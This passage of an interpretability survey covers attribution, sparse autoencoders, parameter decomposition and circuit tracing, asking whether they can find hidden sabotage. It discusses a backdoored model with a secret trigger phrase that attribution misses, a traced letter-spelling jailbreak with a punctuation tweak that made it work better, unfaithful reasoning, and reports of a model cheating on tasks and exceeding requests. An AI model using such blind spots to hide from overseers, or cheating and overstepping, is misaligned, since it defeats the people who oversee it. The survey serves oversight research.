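Real models often lose less than expected when researchers remove a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer led another to increase its effect to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3.

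Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the removed head's original contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division magnifies whatever remains. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

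Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened the true-or-false signal in those neurons, then reversed it. The contributions of later neurons and directions changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup that switched on when the signal failed would have done nothing at first and then started to contribute. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these worked against the main signal.

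On this account, the later components are counterweights that are always present. Suppose the main signal adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 40% of whatever the signal adds, leaving 0.6. Removing the signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6 and the model appears to have repaired 0.4 of the damage. Activation times gradient also gives 0.6, because every step is linear. Such a counterweight therefore makes the direct contribution a poor guide to the total effect, but attribution and ablation still agree. True redundancy, as in the capped sum, is harder to detect.

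Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of judgement and selected components by the words they promote or suppress, so other behaviours may have real backups. They also found that the rescaling step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, which disagrees with the earlier estimate.

### Features that are off

A larger problem for oversight is that attribution works only when the behaviour is present. For example, the model that sabotages code when its prompt contains a secret phrase has a feature that recognises the phrase. On every prompt without the phrase, that feature's activation is zero, so multiplying it by the gradient gives zero. Ablating the feature to zero changes nothing, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give it a score of zero. Measuring activations from their average hardly helps, because the average of such a rare feature is close to zero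 too.

An overseer who wants to use attribution to discover sabotage has to trigger the sabotage first, because attribution can't find the feature until then. More data may not solve this. If the trigger phrase turns up once in ten million tokens, a test on a million tokens has about a one in ten chance of including it, and an attacker could choose a phrase that never turns up by accident. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method needs examples of the bad behaviour for the same reason. They recommend taking these examples from the model's own answers, because attribution is meant to estimate what caused the model to give an answer.

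Comparing a model before and after training is one way to look for suspicious features without naming the behaviour first. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that became less active after training on bad advice, several of which supported good behaviour. But this comparison still relies on activations, so if the test prompts never include the secret phrase, its feature is at zero in both models.

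A second approach is to attribute an output that the model has not produced. An analyst can write sabotaged code, measure how likely the model is to produce it, and calculate the gradient of that likelihood for every latent, including the inactive ones. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish this from attribution proper because the gradient alone identifies latents that could cause an answer, whether or not they are active. The analyst still has to imagine the bad output, and many harmless latents might make it more likely if their activations were increased enough.

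The gradient can also be zero when the behaviour has a threshold. Suppose the tendency to sabotage is

max(0, phrase + coding − 1.5)

where each feature is 0 or 1. With coding on and the phrase feature off, the sum is −0.5, so the tendency is 0 and a small increase in the phrase feature changes nothing. Switching that feature fully on raises the tendency to 0.5. To find it, the analyst would have to switch on each inactive latent in turn, in a context where the model is writing code. That brings back the cost of a forward pass per latent, multiplied by the number of contexts.

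A third approach uses the weights, which contain the connections whether or not anything is active. Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to label components by the true-or-false words they promote or suppress. In normal use, some of these components had no effect on the verdict or worked against it, and they became supportive only after the researchers disturbed the main signal. The alignment between the main neurons' output and a later component's input also predicted how strongly the two were coupled, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. These results suggest that weights can reveal dormant connections. However, the alignment measure does not show whether a connection helps or opposes the behaviour, it covers only direct connections, and the researchers already knew which neurons carried the verdict. Nobody has shown that this method can find an unknown trigger.

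### Dictionaries trained on importance

A standard SAE learns to reproduce activations, so it can use latents for large signals that the model barely uses and miss small ones that matter. Some researchers have tried to make the decomposition itself account for importance.

End-to-end SAEs, which date from 2024, change the training target. Researchers put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and train the SAE to keep the model's output the same. They tested the idea on small models such as GPT-2. Gradient-aware SAEs use gradients when choosing which latents to keep for each input. If one latent has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, a standard SAE that keeps the largest activations favours the first. A gradient-aware SAE would favour the second because its activation multiplied by its gradient is larger (0.5 versus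 0.1).

Both methods still average over the training text. The feature for the secret phrase affects the output on almost none of that text, so training gives little reason to include it.

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the earliest version split a network into components that add up to the original and used attribution to select the few that each example needed. Errors in attribution could therefore affect the decomposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced attribution with a trained network that scores each component's importance on each input, from 0 (safe to remove) to 1. This method recovered the known mechanisms in every toy model its developers tested it on.

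*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced the 2026 successor, which also checks the most damaging combinations of removals. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues allowed 38,912 pieces for the 24 weight matrices in their small language model. About 10,000 ended up in regular use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. They also used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, which is some evidence that the pieces take part in the computation.

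The estimates of importance are still rough. When the researchers ran the model on only the pieces with an importance above zero, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Randomly removing supposedly unimportant pieces did less damage, but removing a carefully chosen combination could do much more. The KL divergence, which measures how far the output moved, was 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching for the worst combination and 25 after 160 rounds. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but the result means that an overseer cannot assume a piece is irrelevant just because its estimated importance is zero.

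The method also treats the capped sum differently from attribution. It cannot give both a and b an importance of zero, because removing both would change the output. But it can mark a as important and b as unimportant, because M stays at 1 as long as a remains. An overseer might then remove a and find that the behaviour continues. To stop a behaviour, an overseer needs to know everything that can produce it, but the importance score only identifies a set of pieces sufficient for the output.

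Dormant mechanisms are a problem here too. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as alive if its average importance was above one in a million. A piece that was essential on one token in ten million, and unused otherwise, would average one in ten million and count as dead. Unlike a feature that an SAE never learned, it would still be somewhere in the decomposition, which includes all the weights. To find it, someone would have to examine the pieces that seem unused on ordinary text.

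### Readable features and effective features

Since no score is reliable alone, an overseer might prefer features that are easy to understand, hoping they also control behaviour. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds on 90 SAEs from three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. To score readability, they had a language model describe each latent and use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. To score steering, they checked whether pushing along a latent introduced the intended concept while the answer stayed fluent and followed the instructions.

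The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, which means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more readable one steers better about 65% of the time. The researchers then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This selection more than doubled the average steering score in each model, but the correlation fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

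The comparison is between whole SAEs, so readable latents may still steer better than unreadable ones in the same dictionary. Steering also shows what a latent can make a model do, which may differ from what the model uses it for. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to substitute readability for a causal test. An auditor who inspects only latents with clear descriptions could overlook some of the most effective ones.

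### Importance can change during training

Even a correct ranking may not last. Anthropic studied harmful actions in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview by cutting transcripts off just before the action and letting the model continue. After post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, cheating on tasks and acting beyond what the user had asked became more common, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

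Anthropic had difficulty explaining these shifts by changes in particular SAE latents. The effects of individual latents, as measured by steering, often changed during post-training, and they were not clearly correlated with how much the latents' activations had shifted. For example, if a latent's activation stayed at 2 while its effect per unit went from 0.5 to −0.5, its contribution would go from 1 to −1, but a monitor that tracked only its activation would detect no change.

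Part of the apparent drift may come from the SAE, which Anthropic trained on one snapshot from post-training and whose latents may describe other snapshots less well. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data explained more than the latents did, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. But if the drift is real, developers who keep training a model would have to repeat the causal tests on each new version, including on latents ruled out by an earlier ranking.

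## Tracing the circuit behind one behaviour

To explain how important features work together, an analyst needs to know the connections between them as well as their ranking. For example, a feature for harmful requests might activate a feature for refusing. A circuit is the set of features and connections that produces one behaviour. Pragmatic researchers hope that isolating the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour will let them leave the rest of the model unexplained. However, something outside the circuit could produce the same behaviour in a situation nobody tested.

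### How to find a circuit

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a good language model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to prune circuits, uses this kind of task to explain the usual procedure:

1. Choose a behaviour and a contrast. Here the behaviour is preferring "Mary" to "John". Changing the second "John" to "Anna" gives a contrasting sentence that no longer favours "Mary".
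2. Score the parts. The analyst treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (blocks of neurons that process each token separately), and its edges carry one node's output to another's input. The small version of GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges. Attribution patching can estimate how much each one contributes to the preference.
3. Prune. The analyst removes the edges that contribute least and stops before the behaviour breaks down.
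4. Test what remains. To check that the circuit is sufficient, the analyst runs the model on the original sentence but gives every edge outside the circuit the value it had on the contrasting sentence. To check that the circuit is necessary, the analyst disables the circuit and leaves everything else alone.

*MechRL* scores sufficiency by comparing the circuit's predictions with the whole model's:

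faithfulness = 1 − D/D_cut

D is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and D_cut is the divergence when every edge is cut. If D_cut is 4 and D is 0.4, the circuit scores 0.9.

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for circuits of 20 neurons behind 16 next-word predictions in a model built for interpretability research. The circuit reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 in 14 cases, but removing it cut the word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. Some words kept much of their probability, which suggests that other pathways supported the same prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, sufficient and necessary all at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

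### From attention heads to features

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of over two dozen attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao points out that each of these heads has 64 channels and that Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the MLP layers. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning in 2023, but still worked with large units such as whole heads. One head can carry many overlapping features, so finding a head in a circuit does not show which of its features matters.

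Marks, Rager and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by building circuits from SAE latents, which they called sparse feature circuits. In one application, they trained a classifier on biographies to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the latents it used, judged from example texts which ones concerned gender, and removed those. The classifier then relied mainly on profession. They needed no examples of female professors or male nurses, and had to interpret only the latents in the circuit.

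The circuits were still hard to read. They could have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic scaled the idea up to one of its production models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a small number of active latents. In the paper's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of about 235 active per token.

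Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error nodes, which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because the error nodes supply what the transcoder missed.

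With the attention patterns and normalization fixed, the contributions to each latent simply add up. If latent s has activation a_s and a connection of weight w to latent t, then

contribution of s to t = a_s × w

Suppose t receives a total input of 3, of which 1.2 comes from one latent, 0.8 from another and 1 from an error node. The analyst can then try to interpret the sources of two thirds of the input. An attribution graph contains these contributions for every active latent, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token, and can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.

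Pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the input to influential nodes that the graph accounts for, counting input from error nodes and pruned nodes as unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the real model and activated latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

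This is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step, but the test is coarse because the researchers changed whole groups of latents at once. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing just one cross-layer latent usually has no effect, because other latents are redundant with it. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, only about 185 latents on average had any effect when removed alone.

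Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of the mechanism.

### What happens to overlap

Tracing one behaviour leaves far fewer features to understand. Most of the 30 million latents are inactive on any one prompt, and pruning removes most of the rest. Tracing also avoids a form of interference between connections. Because so many latents share the same space, two that never occur together can have a strong connection by accident. Such a connection has no effect on a single prompt, because at least one of the two latents is inactive and contributes zero.

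However, this method still requires training a large dictionary first, because it can separate the features on the path only if the dictionary has learned them. That is much of the work that a targeted search was supposed to avoid. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that individual MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transcoder latents were clearly better than neurons on their measures, including how easily a language model could interpret them. If Arora and Wu's newer result holds for behaviours that matter to overseers, analysts could trace those behaviours without training a dictionary.

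Accidental connections become a problem again when an analyst wants a circuit that covers many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by weighting each connection by how strongly the two latents are active together. But if one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero however strong it is. In Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer, which is roughly this kind of connection. The researchers found these connections by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an unfamiliar "Michael Batkin". For the same reason, an analyst could miss a feature that suppressed a refusal unless they thought of the right comparison.

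The error nodes are a more direct obstacle. In one test, a user scrambled the letters of a request to write password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of its answer, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The transcoder was trained on more ordinary text. Dangerous behaviour may also occur on unusual inputs, where a dictionary is most likely to fail.

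Even modest errors compound along a path. If latents account for 80% of the input at each of three steps, they account for only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence along the whole path. The completeness score would be the same whether the missing part was harmless noise or included the feature that determines whether the model answers honestly or lies.

The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word instead of another, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model selected the right option.

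A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps, and its output still matched. Suppose a language model works out from a prompt that it is being tested, and behaves well for that reason. A transcoder with this flaw might connect the words of the prompt directly to the good behaviour. The graph would then omit the model's recognition that it is being tested, which is the step an overseer most needs to know about.

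Testing the graph on the real model can expose such mistakes, but only in the connections tested. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed latents, the effects one layer later were reasonably close to those in the corrected replacement model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### Models built to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models whose circuits would be easy to separate. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post on the method, this also leaves no accidental connections to filter out.

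The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 with every other node frozen at its average value over the training text. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The nodes are much smaller than attention heads, and include single neurons and single channels within a head. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

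One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer contains one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Freezing everything outside such circuits preserved performance, while removing only the circuits severely damaged it.

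The explanation of another circuit gave the researchers predictions they could test on new inputs. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. Both errors occurred in the complete model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This comes close to the evidence that an L6 claim requires, because the explanation predicted failures that nobody had used to construct it.

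The weight-sparse models that yield such clean circuits take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. Making an existing model sparse may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

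The circuits also share parts with the rest of the model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, and the task uses only 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. But it also notes that one weight can play different roles in many circuits. An edit that is safe for one task could therefore disturb another.

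To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. They changed the channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, which became much more likely to use the wrong mark. They suggest training a sparse counterpart only on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute because it would leave most of the dense model unexplained. So far they have tested the translation on only two simple coding tasks.

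### Whether the circuit is the model's own

A circuit's score depends on what the analyst substitutes for the parts of the model outside it. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, and both prompts in a contrasting pair use the same variable name. If the analyst fills in values from the other prompt, everything that depends only on the name keeps working, even outside the circuit, so the resulting circuit leaves out the part of the model that copies the name. Replacing the removed parts with averages over the training text exposes the omission. Similarly, contrasting a lie with an honest answer to the same user could miss whatever the two have in common, such as the model's estimate of what the user already knows.

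The choice of ablation can even reverse the conclusion. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested a circuit for refusing harmful requests. When the removed parts took values from contrasting prompts, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal. Under a harsher ablation, the same circuit pushed the model towards complying. A faithfulness score with a minimum of zero would have hidden this reversal.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than replacing the removed parts with averages.

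*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, gives stronger reasons for doubt. It trained small weight-sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than those of dense models. It then used the pruning method to find a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The resulting circuit was right more than 95% of the time and had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of predicting "he" or "she". The larger size gives some warning, but pruning still found an accurate circuit for a task that training gave the model no reason to learn.

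A second experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the sentences used for pruning named one male and one female character, so a circuit could choose the pronoun equally well from the gender of the first person named or from the opposite of the second person's gender. The whole model must have used something like the first rule, since it was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of those where both characters had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed only the second rule and gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

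An overseer could make the same mistake with a more dangerous behaviour. Several circuits can reproduce the behaviour on the available examples and be easy to read, but lead to different predictions about what the model will do next. Repeating the search and testing the resulting circuits on new inputs would reveal some of these differences.

The pruning method chooses which nodes to remove based on the result, so it can remove important nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, as one commenter explains. The commenter proposes the safeguard used in parameter decomposition, which is to ablate whichever combination of supposedly irrelevant nodes does the most harm. The post's author replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of averages, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have needed about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. The author also expects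 attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning does not directly optimise the output, but has not tested this.

The examples also determine what counts as one behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on separate tasks with circuits found on a mixture. These are its faithfulness scores for two tasks in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with all circuits limited to the same size:

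| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Indirect objects | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The first two circuits barely work on each other's task, so the model apparently uses different mechanisms. Yet a circuit found on the mixed examples scores well on both tasks. An analyst who did not know the examples were mixed might conclude that a single mechanism handles both. "Deception" could easily be such a mixture, with separate circuits for flattering a user, hiding a mistake and keeping a secret. A circuit found on examples of flattery and hidden mistakes might explain little about how the model keeps secrets.

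A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raises the related possibility that every small region of inputs might have its own explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all. Overseers could then understand each case they examined and still be unable to predict the next one.

### Dangerous behaviour in deployed models

Lindsey and colleagues partly traced how a jailbreak produced unsafe behaviour in Haiku, a deployed model. The prompt asks Haiku to join the first letters of several words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions, and then refused to continue. In the attribution graph, separate pathways produced the letters, and the model never combined them into the concept of a bomb before writing the word. A monitor looking for that concept in the prompt would probably have missed the request.

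Haiku did not immediately connect the word with the request for instructions, even after writing it. When the researchers activated a latent representing bomb-making at that point, the model could refuse straight away. They noticed that its refusal began with a new sentence, and predicted that telling it to avoid punctuation would delay the refusal. Adding this instruction made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But the effect of a new sentence seems to depend largely on attention, so the graph did not contain the key mechanism.

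The researchers also found Haiku giving reasoning that did not reflect how it reached its answer. They asked it for 5 times the cosine of a large number and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine. The graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the latents for these steps made that answer less likely, and changing the suggested answer changed the model's reasoning to match. The graph did not explain why the model relied on the suggestion. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find before they started.

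Neither case involves a model pursuing a hidden goal of its own. Lindsey and colleagues did trace parts of a hidden goal in another Claude model, but other researchers had deliberately trained the model to have it. Anthropic has since tried attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

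## What full and targeted dictionaries leave out

Attribution graphs and sparse feature circuits can only show features for which a dictionary has latents. The objection that a targeted search misses dangers nobody thought to look for is therefore a reason to prefer a general-purpose dictionary only if that dictionary would have latents for those dangers.

### What training rewards

Suppose a feature has strength f whenever it is active, its direction has length 1, and no other latent helps to reproduce it. Leaving it out of an SAE adds f² to the squared error each time it appears. If it appears on a fraction p of tokens, a latent for it therefore lowers the average error by about

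p × f²

A feature that appears once in a hundred tokens at strength 1 is worth 0.01. One that appears once in a million tokens at strength 10 is worth 0.0001, so the training incentive to learn it is a hundred times weaker. With unlimited latents, the rare feature would still be worth one, but it has to compete with other features for a fixed number. Rare features also have few training examples. In 500 million tokens, a typical amount of training data for a research SAE, a feature that appears once in ten million tokens turns up about 50 times.

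This reward also doesn't depend on what the feature does. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a standard SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one site, although disrupting that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's output, used only two latents for it. In another experiment they describe, researchers isolated a component that made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of typical concept vectors. When the researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

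### Rare concepts and larger dictionaries

The early evidence on rare concepts came from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but the study's dictionary of 34 million latents covered only about 60% of them (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025). It also had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), the study suggested that reliably capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take a dictionary of a billion latents.

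Nobody has a full list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

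An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions, because the directions overlap and a combination of wrong ones can stand in for a missing one. But how many it finds depends heavily on the type of SAE. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in a real model.

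Models trained on board games offer a more natural test, because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of chess models in which the best SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents picked out properties of the board. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the information was in the activations, but the dictionaries did not isolate much of it.

### The part that no latent explains

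Making a dictionary larger helps less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give this fitted formula for the share of variance that an SAE with n latents leaves unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This comes to about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, and the estimated minimum is 18.6%. That minimum is an extrapolation, so it does not prove that every possible dictionary would leave out that much.

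Researchers call this remainder dark matter. Some of it has a simple structure that the SAE could have learned. In the study behind the formula, a linear function of the activations predicted the error with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. An overseer can measure the error on each input to find where the dictionary does badly, but this does not identify what is missing. A larger dictionary may not help on those inputs, because large dictionaries tended to do badly on the same inputs as small ones.

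The missing part can also affect the model's output more than its size suggests. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a model with 3 billion parameters. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction disturbed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. A second network reduced the SAE's error by 23% by predicting part of it from the active latents alone. Claflin attributes this to models storing how concepts combine as well as the concepts themselves. But about 95% of the correction came from the linear part of the second network, and Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of that.

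### Split features and silent latents

Even when a dictionary covers a feature, the SAE may split it among many latents instead of giving it one of its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that in GPT-2 a feature with only two values, the order of two names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common. They also showed that training can favour splitting even when there are no more features to find. On artificial data with only two underlying features, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

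Absorption is harder to notice. If a model has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "short", a faithful SAE would activate two latents on "short". But the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and leaving the S latent off. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which a latent for words beginning with S agreed fairly well with a linear probe but did not activate on "short".

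Similarly, a deception latent might fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent covers it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that the texts that activate a "harmful requests" latent cannot show which harmful requests it misses. Finding those requires an independent collection of harmful requests. An overseer who has one could use it to train a linear probe, which did better than SAE latents in Smith and colleagues' test.

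A larger dictionary may cover more rare features but have more gaps of this kind. In tests on first letters, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases and became more common as dictionaries grew wider and sparser. Very small dictionaries instead merge features that tend to occur together.

### A different dictionary from each random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that 30% of the features were shared between runs. If a dictionary were a complete list of the model's features, each run should have produced the same list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but should not be treated as an exhaustive list.

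Other studies found much more agreement. Shi and colleagues report 94% agreement for a pair of SAEs with only 3,072 latents each. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Across these three results, agreement is lower for larger dictionaries, but the models and methods also differ.

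The average combines two groups of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment: many that appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group that appeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable latents from different runs also lay in roughly the same part of the activation space, so the SAEs seem to have divided up the same information in different ways.

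This is reassuring for most purposes, because the unstable latents carry little of what the model uses to predict ordinary text. It is less reassuring for an overseer looking for a secret trigger phrase, which is also a rare surface detail. Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the most reproducible latents of several runs, and these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. But keeping only reproducible latents could discard a rare one that appeared in a single run. An auditor worried about triggers might do better to inspect the latents from every run, though the list would be longer.

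### How well near-random directions score

A dictionary with clear labels and good test scores may still have learned little about the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which the researchers fixed or restricted one part. In some, the encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. In another, each decoder direction had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. The main experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 74,000 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the summary scores:

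| Test | Ordinary SAE | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a latent's description whether a text activates it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests. The researchers think dictionary size alone can raise scores on the third, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. They conclude that the tests are inadequate but do not claim that SAEs are useless.

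An SAE with "near-random" directions can also learn more than that term may suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned component, and the SAE's other parts can be trained freely. When researchers froze the decoder directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, although concept detection was about as good as before. The ordinary SAEs also had a clearer advantage when a detector could use five latents instead of one.

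Makelov and colleagues ran a similar control on a task whose circuit was already known, and the SAE with frozen directions did much worse. So some tests can show that an SAE has learned something about the model, but this one required researchers to know beforehand which features mattered.

### Dictionaries for a chosen domain

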